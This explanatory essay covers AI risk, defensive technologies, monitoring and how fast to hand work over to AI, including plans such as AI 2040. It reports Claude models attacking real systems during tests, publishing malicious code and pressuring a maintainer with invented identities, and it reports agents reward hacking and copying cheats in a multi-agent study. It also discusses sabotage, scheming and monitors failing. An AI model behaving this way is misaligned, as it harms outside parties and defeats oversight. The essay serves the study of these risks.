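Tom Davidson, who also studies AI risk, proposed a test. The company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defenses, and human experts separately write their own list. If the AI misses an excellent idea that the experts found, that is a sign of sabotage, and the company can train the behavior away. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant. He said OpenAI could be doing much more to prevent dangerous concentrations of power, yet few people treat its inaction as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company has far more power over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI, and that it would make a real difference if the whole staff insisted on building defenses. Kokotajlo accepted this but had imagined the company's leaders trusting the AI and only a few junior employees being suspicious.

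They also disagreed about how far a trustworthy AI can lag behind the leader. Kokotajlo fears that six months is too far, and expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set its developer back more than three months. Davidson thinks six months matters little when installing physical equipment takes years. The answer depends heavily on the speed of progress. A leader six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival if AI capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Finnveden expects hostile AIs to cooperate against people and divide the gains, so having more companies near the front doesn't help if none of their AIs is trustworthy.

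Kokotajlo's answer is a strong argument against relying on defenses that only a future AI could design or operate, but a much weaker one against relying on defenses that already exist. A respirator stored in a warehouse works even if a later AI is hostile, so this dispute is a good reason to build simple physical protection early.

People can also use work from an AI they don't trust if they can check it. For example, a small, simple program can verify every step of a mathematical proof that other software has some property. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, Buterin argued in September 2026 that an AI able to prove famous theorems could also prove that a program is secure. The hard part is defining "secure", which he says can take more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. Thane Ruthenis, another participant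 in the 2025 discussion, thinks that a superintelligence would exploit bugs in the checking program or people's misunderstanding of what it had proved. That would limit how long such proofs remain trustworthy, but it's little reason to refuse them from today's systems.

### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a narrower plan that he calls "AI for AI safety", in which AI does much of the work of making AI safe. He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI helps with AI research, which produces better AI, which helps even more. In the safety loop, AI that is still safe to use helps people test and control AI systems, secure computers against them and enforce limits on their development. That work makes it safe to use a somewhat stronger AI, which does the work better. The plan succeeds if the safety loop outpaces the capability loop or slows it down.

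Suppose the best AI has a capability of 100 on some scale, and people could safely manage AI up to a limit of 150. If capability grows by 10% a month and the limit by 6%, AI passes the limit after about 11 months. If help from AI makes the limit grow by 10% a month too, AI never passes it.

Carlsmith is especially interested in the range where AI is capable enough to transform safety work but can't yet overpower people, given the precautions they have taken. If this range runs from 100 to 200 on some scale of capability, and AI capability doubles every year, the world spends a year in it. That time falls to three months if capability doubles every three months. Precautions that raised the upper end to 400 would double the time in either case.

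A society that can hold AI back for only a limited time would do well to spend much of that time in this range, because each month there yields far more safety work than a month before reaching it. This resembles Bostrom's advice to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause. Carlsmith admits that under such plans, people who race to the edge and promise to stop at the last second may not stop. Above this range, AI could overpower people, so their safety would depend on AI choosing not to.

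The main objection is that there may be no safety loop to match the capability loop. Capability researchers get quick and fairly clear feedback because they can test whether a new model solves more problems than the old one. But a model that passes its safety tests may be safe, or it may have learned to behave well when tested. If people can't tell which, a thousand AI researchers could produce safety results quickly without anyone knowing which ones to believe. On this view, AI labor will mostly speed up capability research until people have made a fundamental advance in alignment by themselves. Carlsmith says the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, go even further. They think people would first have to enhance their own abilities, which would require a long worldwide pause.

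He thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help now, since a long global pause is so hard to achieve. But he takes seriously the objection that people might be unable to judge the AI's safety work, that the AI might deliberately do that work badly, or that any AI good enough to help might already be too dangerous.

The loop probably works for some tasks and not for others. AI already finds software flaws that people can confirm, and making computers harder to break into restricts what a hostile AI could do. There is much less reason to be confident that the loop works for judging an AI's goals, where mistakes would matter most. Zvi writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that the computer scientist Boaz Barak also hopes monitoring and trustworthy AIs can keep untrustworthy ones in check, but expects this to fail on the current path. Zvi adds that the plan would need a cap on the speed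 of progress and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

### Telling protective tools from dangerous ones

Any plan to build defenses first assumes that people can recognize a defensive technology before they build it. Buterin concedes that some cases are unclear, such as nuclear technology, since nuclear weapons favor attack but nuclear power favors neither side.

Biology has many such cases. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange classes AI protein design as neutral because it can help people design treatments for a disease or make it worse. He argues that helping both sides equally isn't good enough where attack is already easier than defense. Tools that identify an engineered pathogen and trace it to the laboratory that made it are better, since they give an attacker nothing to use.

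He recommends that funders ask two questions from Jason Matheny, who runs RAND. How long would a major rival state need to turn this technology into a weapon after learning about it, and how long would a well-funded terrorist group need? The answers will be guesses, but a funder who asks in advance can still choose another project.

Whether a tool helps attackers or defenders often depends less on the technology than on who gets it first. An AI that finds software flaws can help either side, so under Project Glasswing it favors defenders only while they keep their head start. Air filters and vaccines favor defenders even without a head start.

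### Who pays for protection

Many defenses mostly benefit people who don't pay for them, so companies build too few. Buterin has long promoted quadratic funding, in which a common fund tops up private donations according to a formula:

Total for a project = (sum of the square roots of all donations)²

Under quadratic funding, a project that receives $1 from each of 100 people gets $10,000 in total, if the fund is large enough, while a project that receives $100 from one person gets only $100. Wide support therefore counts for much more than one rich donor. In his 2025 essay on d/acc, Buterin admits that this can become a popularity contest, in which obscure software that everyone depends on gets nothing. The method can also fund harmful projects as readily as protective ones. Buterin wrote in 2023 that, in the extreme, it would fund both sides of a war. He once proposed letting people pay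 to reduce a project's funding, but many people hated the idea.

His newer scheme, deep funding, asks jurors easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then extend the jurors' answers to thousands of other comparisons, and the organizers give most weight to the models that agree best with the jurors. The scheme may distribute money more sensibly, but someone still has to supply it.

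Buterin has put $40 million into secure hardware, biological defense and cybersecurity, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* (October 2026). The British AI Biosecurity Lab has a budget of up to £300 million, and Anthropic has offered its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in free model use.

These sums can't simply be added up as spending on protection, because the "up to" figures are maximums and free use of a model mainly helps find flaws. Open-source projects lack people to fix those flaws, so another million dollars would probably do more good if spent on maintainers' salaries than on AI credits.

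### Getting a defense into use

Moulange's main complaint is that people stop once they have invented something. In his example of a typical paper, researchers claim in the summary that their new AI tool will speed up vaccine development. They post the code online, but nobody has asked vaccine developers whether they need the tool or whether it is better than what they already use. The developers may never hear of it, or may need a month to get it running because the instructions are so bad. The tool contributes to defense only once it helps them work faster or better.

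Even a finished product may not reach people. Moulange cites GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine and then essentially shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Paying customers usually force a company to make something useful, so he would like to see more startups in this field. Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, has run a program for defensive acceleration. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, used an interview with Buterin to promote it. But some of the most important defenses have no paying customers, and others have to stay secret. For these, Moulange wants developers to confirm that the intended users want the tool, give them early versions and measure how much it helps.

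Measurement is especially important for judging whether risk is rising or falling. The Active Site trial tested how much AI helps novices, which is mainly relevant to the risk of attacks. Moulange wants similar randomized trials with professional defenders in government, universities and industry. Researchers can't tell from the results for novices whether attackers or defenders gain more unless someone also measures how much faster a defense laboratory identifies a pathogen or tests a treatment with AI.

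He also found that defenders often had worse AI than the public. Many academics lacked paid subscriptions, and government computer systems are slow to change. In June 2025 OpenAI said it would give vetted institutions especially helpful models for biology. When Moulange wrote, apparently later that year, many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company. Glasswing has since shown that a company can put defenders first in software, where the defenders include some of its largest customers.

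### Whether defenses come in time

OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives its author's personal views, describes a pattern in which AI acquires a skill and people rush to use it for good before criminals use it for harm. The author spoke during a wave of disclosures of serious software flaws that some called "Black October", and expected the next such emergency to begin before that one ended.

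Buterin's optimism draws on environmental history. London's smog and the hole in the ozone layer were products of technology, and people fixed them with better technology and deliberate effort. But in those cases the harm came first and people survived it, which gave them decades to respond. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people prepare for harm they haven't yet suffered. In 2025 he asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. He added that even Covid-19 didn't lead to massive investment in fast defenses against the next pandemic.

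In the running example of a ten-year handover at a 2% yearly hazard, suppose a set of defenses would halve the hazard once in place. The total risk of the handover falls from 22.2% to 15.7% if the defenses are ready after two years, but only to 19.0% if they take six. The slow handover is safer than an immediate one, which carries a 20% risk, as long as the defenses are ready within about seven years. These figures assume that nothing else changes. If attackers' tools double the hazard in the meantime, the same defenses only bring it back to 2%.

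### Watching for misuse

Monitoring can start much sooner than most other defenses because it doesn't require millions of hospitals, shops and households to install anything. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check users' requests from the first day, refuse dangerous ones, close accounts and alert the authorities.

Monitoring for misuse is difficult because serious attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning a major attack. Monitoring software flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. The company then has about 100,000 flagged accounts, of which only one in 1,100 belongs to an attacker. Closing them all would punish many innocent users, such as students, novelists and worried parents, and reviewing them all would take a large staff.

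Identity checks and tiered access reduce the problem. Suppose the company offers its most dangerous capabilities only to 100,000 people whose identity and profession it has checked, and ten of the attackers pass the checks. The same software now flags about 109 accounts in this group, and one in twelve belongs to an attacker. A small team can investigate all the flagged accounts. The other 90 attackers have only the weaker version. But the result depends heavily on the checks, since a criminal who passes them may face almost no barrier except monitoring, as at Anthropic's access level for authorized attacks.

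The number of accounts a company closes for misuse is poor evidence about whether misuse is rising. If it closes twice as many accounts as last year, misuse may have doubled, the service may have twice as many users, or the detection software may have improved. Testers could help separate these explanations by posing as attackers and recording how often the company notices.

Developers can't monitor open-weight models for misuse, because they never see users' requests. If half of all would-be attackers use such models, even perfect monitoring of commercial services can stop only the other half. Open models are four to seven months behind commercial ones in hacking skills, so monitoring can keep any particular skill from attackers for only about that long.

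Developers of open models can instead leave dangerous skills out. iProUP reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately omitted advanced attack skills from the training data of Kimi 3.1, and that Buterin supported the decision. The earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of such skills, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading closed American models. Every copy of the model has this limit, which also makes it less useful to security teams that need to think like attackers. Moonshot's decision doesn't prevent another developer from releasing a model with these skills.

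Buterin prefers this approach because it restricts what a model can do and treats every user alike. He fears that the alternative is identity checks for every conversation, intrusive surveillance and a society that sorts people into classes of citizen by their credentials and nationality. A self-taught programmer in Argentina who maintains important software might fail a check that an employee of a large American bank would pass, although both are defenders.

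Monitoring also gives power to whoever controls it. People ask AI systems about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and software that searches these conversations for terrorists could search them for dissidents just as easily. Buterin warned in 2023 that some governments already let protests go ahead and then use surveillance to find the participants. He worried that AI could allow a political elite of 500 people to control a country.

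Cryptography could prevent some of this loss of privacy. A zero-knowledge proof lets a person show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a biologist could prove that a recognized university employs her without giving her name. Buterin's 2023 essay includes a design for a social network that can penalize users without knowing who they are, and an AI company could perhaps exclude abusers in a similar way. But the company would still see what people ask, and someone would have to decide which universities to recognize.

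He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves, because making everyone harder to hurt doesn't require watching everyone. Kokotajlo agrees when both are possible, but points out that societies catch murderers because it isn't feasible for everyone to wear body armor. He would decide case by case. For software and airborne disease, defenses exist or are within reach, and monitoring is mainly useful until enough of them are in place. For an attack that nobody knows how to block, the only options may be to watch the people who could carry it out or to keep the capability from spreading.

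## Failures of the AI systems themselves, and how fast to hand over

An AI that patches software, checks DNA orders or searches for misuse is doing delegated work, and it can fail or fall into the wrong hands. The hazard rate during a handover therefore has two parts. The outside hazard comes from the dangers that people use AI to manage, such as terrorists, hostile governments and other companies' AI systems, and the internal hazard comes from the AI that manages them.

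Suppose defensive AI halves an outside hazard of 2% a year but adds an internal hazard. The total falls to 1.5% if the internal hazard is 0.5%, but rises to 2.5% if it is 1.5%. People could easily mistake the second case for the first, because they would see fewer successful attacks in both, and a fault in the defensive AI might show only in an emergency.

The risk from the AI systems' own failures may grow faster than the share of work people hand over. For example, a government might make 1,000 important decisions a year and have enough staff to check 200 of the AI's decisions properly. If AI makes 400 of the decisions, 200 go unchecked. Doubling the AI's decisions to 800 triples the number that go unchecked, to 600.

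Practice under supervision should make the AI fail less often per decision, because each failure that people catch gives them something to fix. The table below assumes that AI gets 1% of its decisions badly wrong in the first year, and that people then cut this rate by either 50% or 10% each year.

| Year | Decisions by AI | Unchecked decisions | Failures missed if the rate halves yearly | Failures missed if the rate falls by a tenth yearly |
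|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 800 | 600 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 800 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 800 | 1.0 | 5.8 |

The number of missed failures rises by half and then drops below its starting level if people learn fast, but it more than triples and stays high if they learn slowly. Delegating more slowly would help in both cases. If the government had kept AI at 400 decisions through year three, fast learning would have cut the number of missed failures to 0.5 that year, though people learn only from failures they recognize.

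### Claude models that attacked real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a fictional target. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

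Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. A closer study found two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, a tendency to ignore or explain away evidence that the targets were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when those signs were unmistakable.

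Such attacks were rare in Anthropic's records. Its first search of about 141,000 test records found six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500. But when researchers rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. This suggests the attacks were rare mostly because the situation was rare. An organization that delegates ten times as much work will probably meet about ten times as many unusual situations, even if the model stays the same.

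There is also some evidence that supervised practice helps. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time in the simulations, and Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally become less common across its released models. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently in a real system. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this serious in Mythos 5, and the company learned about it from attacks on outsiders.

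The case also shows that an AI monitor can repeat the mistakes of the AI it watches. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact. This monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

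In a separate set of tests by the UK's AISI, Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, without success.

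Models differ greatly in how readily they do this. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. So a developer can apparently train a model that rarely behaves this way. But a government that had come to trust earlier Claude models through years of practice could have lost much of the safety it had gained by switching to Mythos 5. This is a reason to repeat part of the supervised trial after every major update.

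In the four incidents from September's assessment, the models kept to their assigned tasks, didn't work together and didn't hide what they had done. Testers had also switched off safeguards that Anthropic's public models have. The incidents are therefore evidence of recklessness in delegated work, but much weaker evidence that AI would try to take control.

### An AI tool in the attackers' hands

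Even if an AI's reasoning has no fault, it can do harm in the work it has been given if an attacker gains control of it. In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes how they infected an employee's computer through a fake recruitment process, then used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' machines. One of these machines had a permission that let the hackers run their own software and reach the systems that authorize payments.

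It is unclear whether the theft would have failed without the AI tool. Binance's account, quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), lists the tool as one of several techniques. AI had also played a part months earlier, in June, when an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered program that exposed information about his role and colleagues.

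In this case the outside hazard and the internal hazard interacted. An AI assistant needs access to many machines and files to be useful, and whoever takes it over gets the same access. If a company gives its assistant access to 50 engineers' computers instead of five, a single break-in can reach ten times as many machines, even if attackers are no more skilled and the assistant works as its makers intended.

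Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the October theft was the only one to succeed, the company stopped 98% of the attacks and still suffered the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. It has since rebuilt its AI tools and access controls and expanded its use of AI to spot unusual behavior. That is a reasonable response, but it hands more work to AI after delegation has already failed once, and a system that monitors every employee is itself a valuable target.

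Binance could recover because money can be replaced. It froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and by early November it had replenished 98% of the affected assets. A society that lost control of an AI running its power grid or its army might have no reserve to draw on.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Organizations increasingly use many AI agents that build on one another's work, so one agent's failure can lead others to fail. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

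Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. A cheating agent made its code produce the wrong answer the test expected.

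In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. The figures below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
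| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

When teams started with an empty record, a third of the agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 agents that had an empty team record and instructions without the sentence.

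These results undermine a common reason for using several agents, that their mistakes should be independent. If 16 agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, the chance that at least half of them cheated would be less than 1 in 200,000, but the chance that at least one did would be 69%. If an automatic check accepts that agent's cheating and the others can see it, most of them may cheat too. An organization that uses AI agents to check each other may therefore have much less protection than the number of agents suggests.

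Rejecting a cheat doesn't necessarily stop other agents from copying it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, possibly because they had found a method that works. When work is partly handed over to AI, a supervisor who catches a failure therefore also has to keep it from spreading, for instance by removing it from the shared record, though Vaid didn't test this.

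Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from a single agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents and planting one cheater in each. Every agent could see an unlabeled record of six neighbors' work. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

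The timing of a warning mattered a lot. 20% of warned agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. This favors having people, or tests hidden from the agents, check work when it first enters the shared record. Occasional audits afterward would come too late to stop most agents from copying an accepted cheat.

There are also reasons to doubt that the habit lasts. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents on the second problem followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in other researchers'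 work, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a ranking from one setting may not hold in another.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating starts in real companies. But most safety tests measure how an agent behaves when working alone, and the results show that this can be a poor predictor of how it behaves in a team.

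### A race between failures and repairs

The research group EleutherAI has modeled what happens when AI that misbehaves helps to build the next generation of AI. The model divides the AI labor that goes into new systems into cooperative work, which makes later systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee. Even cooperative work accidentally produces some uncooperative AI, and monitors and repairs remove some of it.

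In a simplified version of EleutherAI's model, if 5% of cooperative work turns uncooperative in each generation and repairs recover 15% of uncooperative work, the uncooperative share settles at 25%, where the amount recovered equals the amount turning uncooperative. In the full model, people rely on AI to do the monitoring, so a larger uncooperative share also weakens the repairs, and beyond some point the share can keep growing.

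The central estimate in the full model also settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. Either halving the accidental production of uncooperative AI or making detection and repair three to six times as effective would bring the share just under 10%. These figures probably overstate the present danger, because the model treats all misbehavior as spreading to later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today.

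In this model, people keep or lose control over the course of a long handoff, not in a single event. The running example treats the step risk as a one-time risk, but here it is a hazard that people have to manage throughout. Observed misbehavior usually rises with actual misbehavior, which gives them some warning. But for every path that ends well, the model has another that looks almost the same and ends badly.

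Failure could come soon after AI starts doing half of the work. On the median failing path, uncooperative behavior passes 20% when AI contributes ten times as much labor as people, roughly 1.4 years after the two were equal. On the fastest paths, it passes 20% when AI contributes twice as much, about five months after they were equal. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by METR that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and potentially up to three times. If this speedup is comparable to the labor ratios above, AI contributes between 0.9 and two times as much labor as people at Anthropic, which would already be entering the range where the fastest failures occur.

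### The case for handing over early

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that in a rush, handing over early may be safer than waiting as long as possible, even if AI systems can fail in these ways. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing over when AI is only slightly more capable than the job requires. In that job, AI would do almost all the work of making its successors capable and safe, protect people against outside dangers and make strategic decisions.

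Greenblatt favors handing over to weaker AI mainly because it is less likely to be a schemer, meaning an AI that hides its real aims until it can act on them. People can also check a weaker AI's work more easily, and it would have more difficulty seizing power. He would probably choose AI whose judgment is no better than that of top human experts, though it might still work more than 30 times as fast as people.

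The first AI to take over the work could be imperfect if it were trustworthy and wise enough to make its successors more so. Each generation would then correct the faults of the last. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this can happen, but not about how hard it is to build a first AI that good. Given a good start and a lead of about a month over outside dangers, he tentatively gives AI a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks. That estimate leaves out much of the problem, because the argument mostly assumes that people have already dealt with scheming by other means.

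In a simplified version of the argument, a company with good intentions is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. Suppose a reckless rival is three months away from AI that rapidly improves itself. Protecting the world from that rival might require advances in machine learning, strategy and even philosophy that would take human researchers 25 to 125 years, which is 100 to 500 times longer than the time available.

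AI might do the work fast enough, but having people check it would slow it down. If AI thinks 50 times as fast as people, works around the clock (a factor of three) and replaces 1,000 researchers with 100,000 copies (a factor of 10 to 20), it would work 1,500 to 3,000 times as fast, which leaves considerable room for wasted effort. But people checking the work have to read it, learn the new methods and develop a feel for them, which is nearly as hard as doing the work. On the argument's assumptions, even good tools for checking would allow only about a tenfold speedup. Three months would then yield two and a half years of checked work, a tenth of the minimum.

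The company also has to divide its lead between training the AI, testing it and putting it to work. Each extra month of training leaves less time for the other two and produces an AI better at deceiving its testers. A company that waits too long needs an even more capable AI to finish in time, and training that AI uses up more of the lead.

This version has several acknowledged weaknesses. It assumes that the leading company is reasonable, and that larger models are more likely to scheme, which may be false. It treats a catastrophe next month as no worse than one in six months, although in the meantime the rival might stumble or governments might step in. It also leaves out the danger of a company's leaders or a government using an obedient AI to seize power. Better checks on the AI would not stop people who control those checks. The conclusion also depends on several uncertain numbers. For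 example, if people could check work at 100 times human speed, the smallest workload would fit into three months without an unchecked handoff.

The incidents of 2026 raise another difficulty for the plan, which depends on a short period of testing before people give up control. Anthropic's tests missed the recklessness of Mythos 5, and tests of single agents would have missed most of the cheating in Vaid's teams. Greenblatt himself says that a rushed handoff carries huge risks and that more time would be far better. He also allows for deferring to AI task by task, with people doing the work they can't yet trust it to do, which is closer to partial delegation than to handing over everything at once.

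### A decade by agreement

Greenblatt also co-wrote, with five others, the most detailed plan for getting that time. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, explains the plan's four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. Governments would prevent AI from improving itself explosively, so that research continues at a more ordinary pace. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Other companies and countries would catch up, so that no small group holds all the power. Governments would also keep the slowdown reversible by agreeing to destroy data centers built since the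 deal if the deal collapses.

The last principle deals with a danger that the pause creates. Computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so a race that resumed after several years might have ten or even 100 times as much and move much faster than the original.

Each country would regulate its own companies and verify what the others were doing. The plan's supporters think this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare and inspect. They estimate that verification equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data center.

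In the scenario, AI development would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts. Life would still change very fast, with only 8% of Americans in paid jobs by 2036 or 2037 and countries limiting economic growth to one doubling a year. During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs would help people learn how to make more capable AI safe. If this work didn't succeed, the pause could continue past 2040.

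Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough for this, and he objects to a rushed handoff for the same reason. Tests may not expose an AI that is scheming, and developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, though he finds it plausible that trustworthy AI researchers working 100 times as fast as people could solve the problem in a few years.

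He still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if the world follows the plan, and calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He prefers it because he thinks every alternative is worse. Spread evenly over ten years, 15% is a hazard of about 1.6% a year, a little below the 2% in the running example. The 15% also includes the risk from the final handoff.

### The hazard curve behind each plan

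The two proposals differ mainly in the outside hazard they expect. The case for early handoff assumes that this hazard will soon rise steeply, because a reckless rival is only months away, and that only very capable AI can reduce it. People would therefore accept a large internal risk at once to avoid a larger outside one. Plan A assumes that governments can stop the race and so keep the outside hazard low for a decade, while supervised work reduces the internal hazard.

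Suppose, for illustration, that an immediate handoff carries a 30% risk. If the outside hazard is 5% a month, waiting three months lowers the total risk only if safety work cuts the handoff risk below about 19%. If an agreement holds the outside hazard at 1% a year, waiting ten years lowers the total risk as long as the handoff risk falls below about 23%. The ten-year wait is easier to justify because it adds less cumulative hazard (0.10 instead of 0.15) and allows 40 times as long for safety work.

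More time also makes human checking less of an obstacle. If checked work proceeds at ten times human speed, a decade produces 100 years' worth, which would cover most of the 25-to-125-year range in the argument for early handoff. That argument is therefore strongest when nobody can lengthen the lead.

Plan A's curve is less smooth than this comparison suggests, because the agreement could break down. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of a collapse within ten years would be 40%. If half of all collapses led to catastrophe, collapses alone would bring the risk to 20%, more than Kokotajlo's 15% for all causes together. His estimate therefore requires a sturdier agreement, or a way to make a collapse less deadly, such as destroying the new data centers.

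Spreading expert-level AI to many companies and countries also increases the number of people who could misuse it. Plan A limits this to some extent. Companies would publish "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*, and keeping the weights private would let them monitor their users. But the published methods would help others train their own models.

In the online discussion of the plan, one critic told the AI Futures Project that someone will probably discover a method efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controls on giant data centers would then fail, and a rule that companies publish their research would spread the method everywhere. The critic would restrict the research itself, as governments restrict knowledge about nuclear weapons. Another participant replied that if officials from both countries sat in each other's laboratories,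 both governments would learn the method and either could secretly use it. Defenders of the plan point out that most progress in methods has depended on large amounts of computing power.

Others want a much longer pause. One alternative would try to gain more than 25 years, and another would severely limit the supply of computing power, which one supporter thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A calls the longest pause a serious option that might even be better than its own proposal. By contrast, some critics doubt that AI will advance suddenly enough to make such an agreement necessary, since its effects on daily life have so far lagged well behind its test scores.

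Critics also find the scenario's final step too abrupt. In it, experts begin to trust AI in 2039 and hand over in 2040, which gives the public very little time to understand the decision or consent to it. Even when a handover takes ten years, most of the risk from its steps can come from the last step.

The political objections may be the most serious. A reader of the project's announcement argued that a US government worried about AI would be more likely to take over the companies than to sign an agreement with China and leave them in private hands. Other critics think that fear of disruption at home will make both governments cautious anyway, and that calling their relationship a race could help start one. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because much Chinese progress builds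 on American progress.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes what it would take for the country to rise to the occasion. The post puts the chance that governments adopt the plan, or something like it, at only 5 to 20%. If the risk of catastrophe were 60% without the plan and 15% with it, a 10% chance of adoption would lower the overall risk only to 55.5%. Most of the remaining risk comes from scenarios where governments reach no agreement, and in those, people may have to decide within months which work AI can safely take over.
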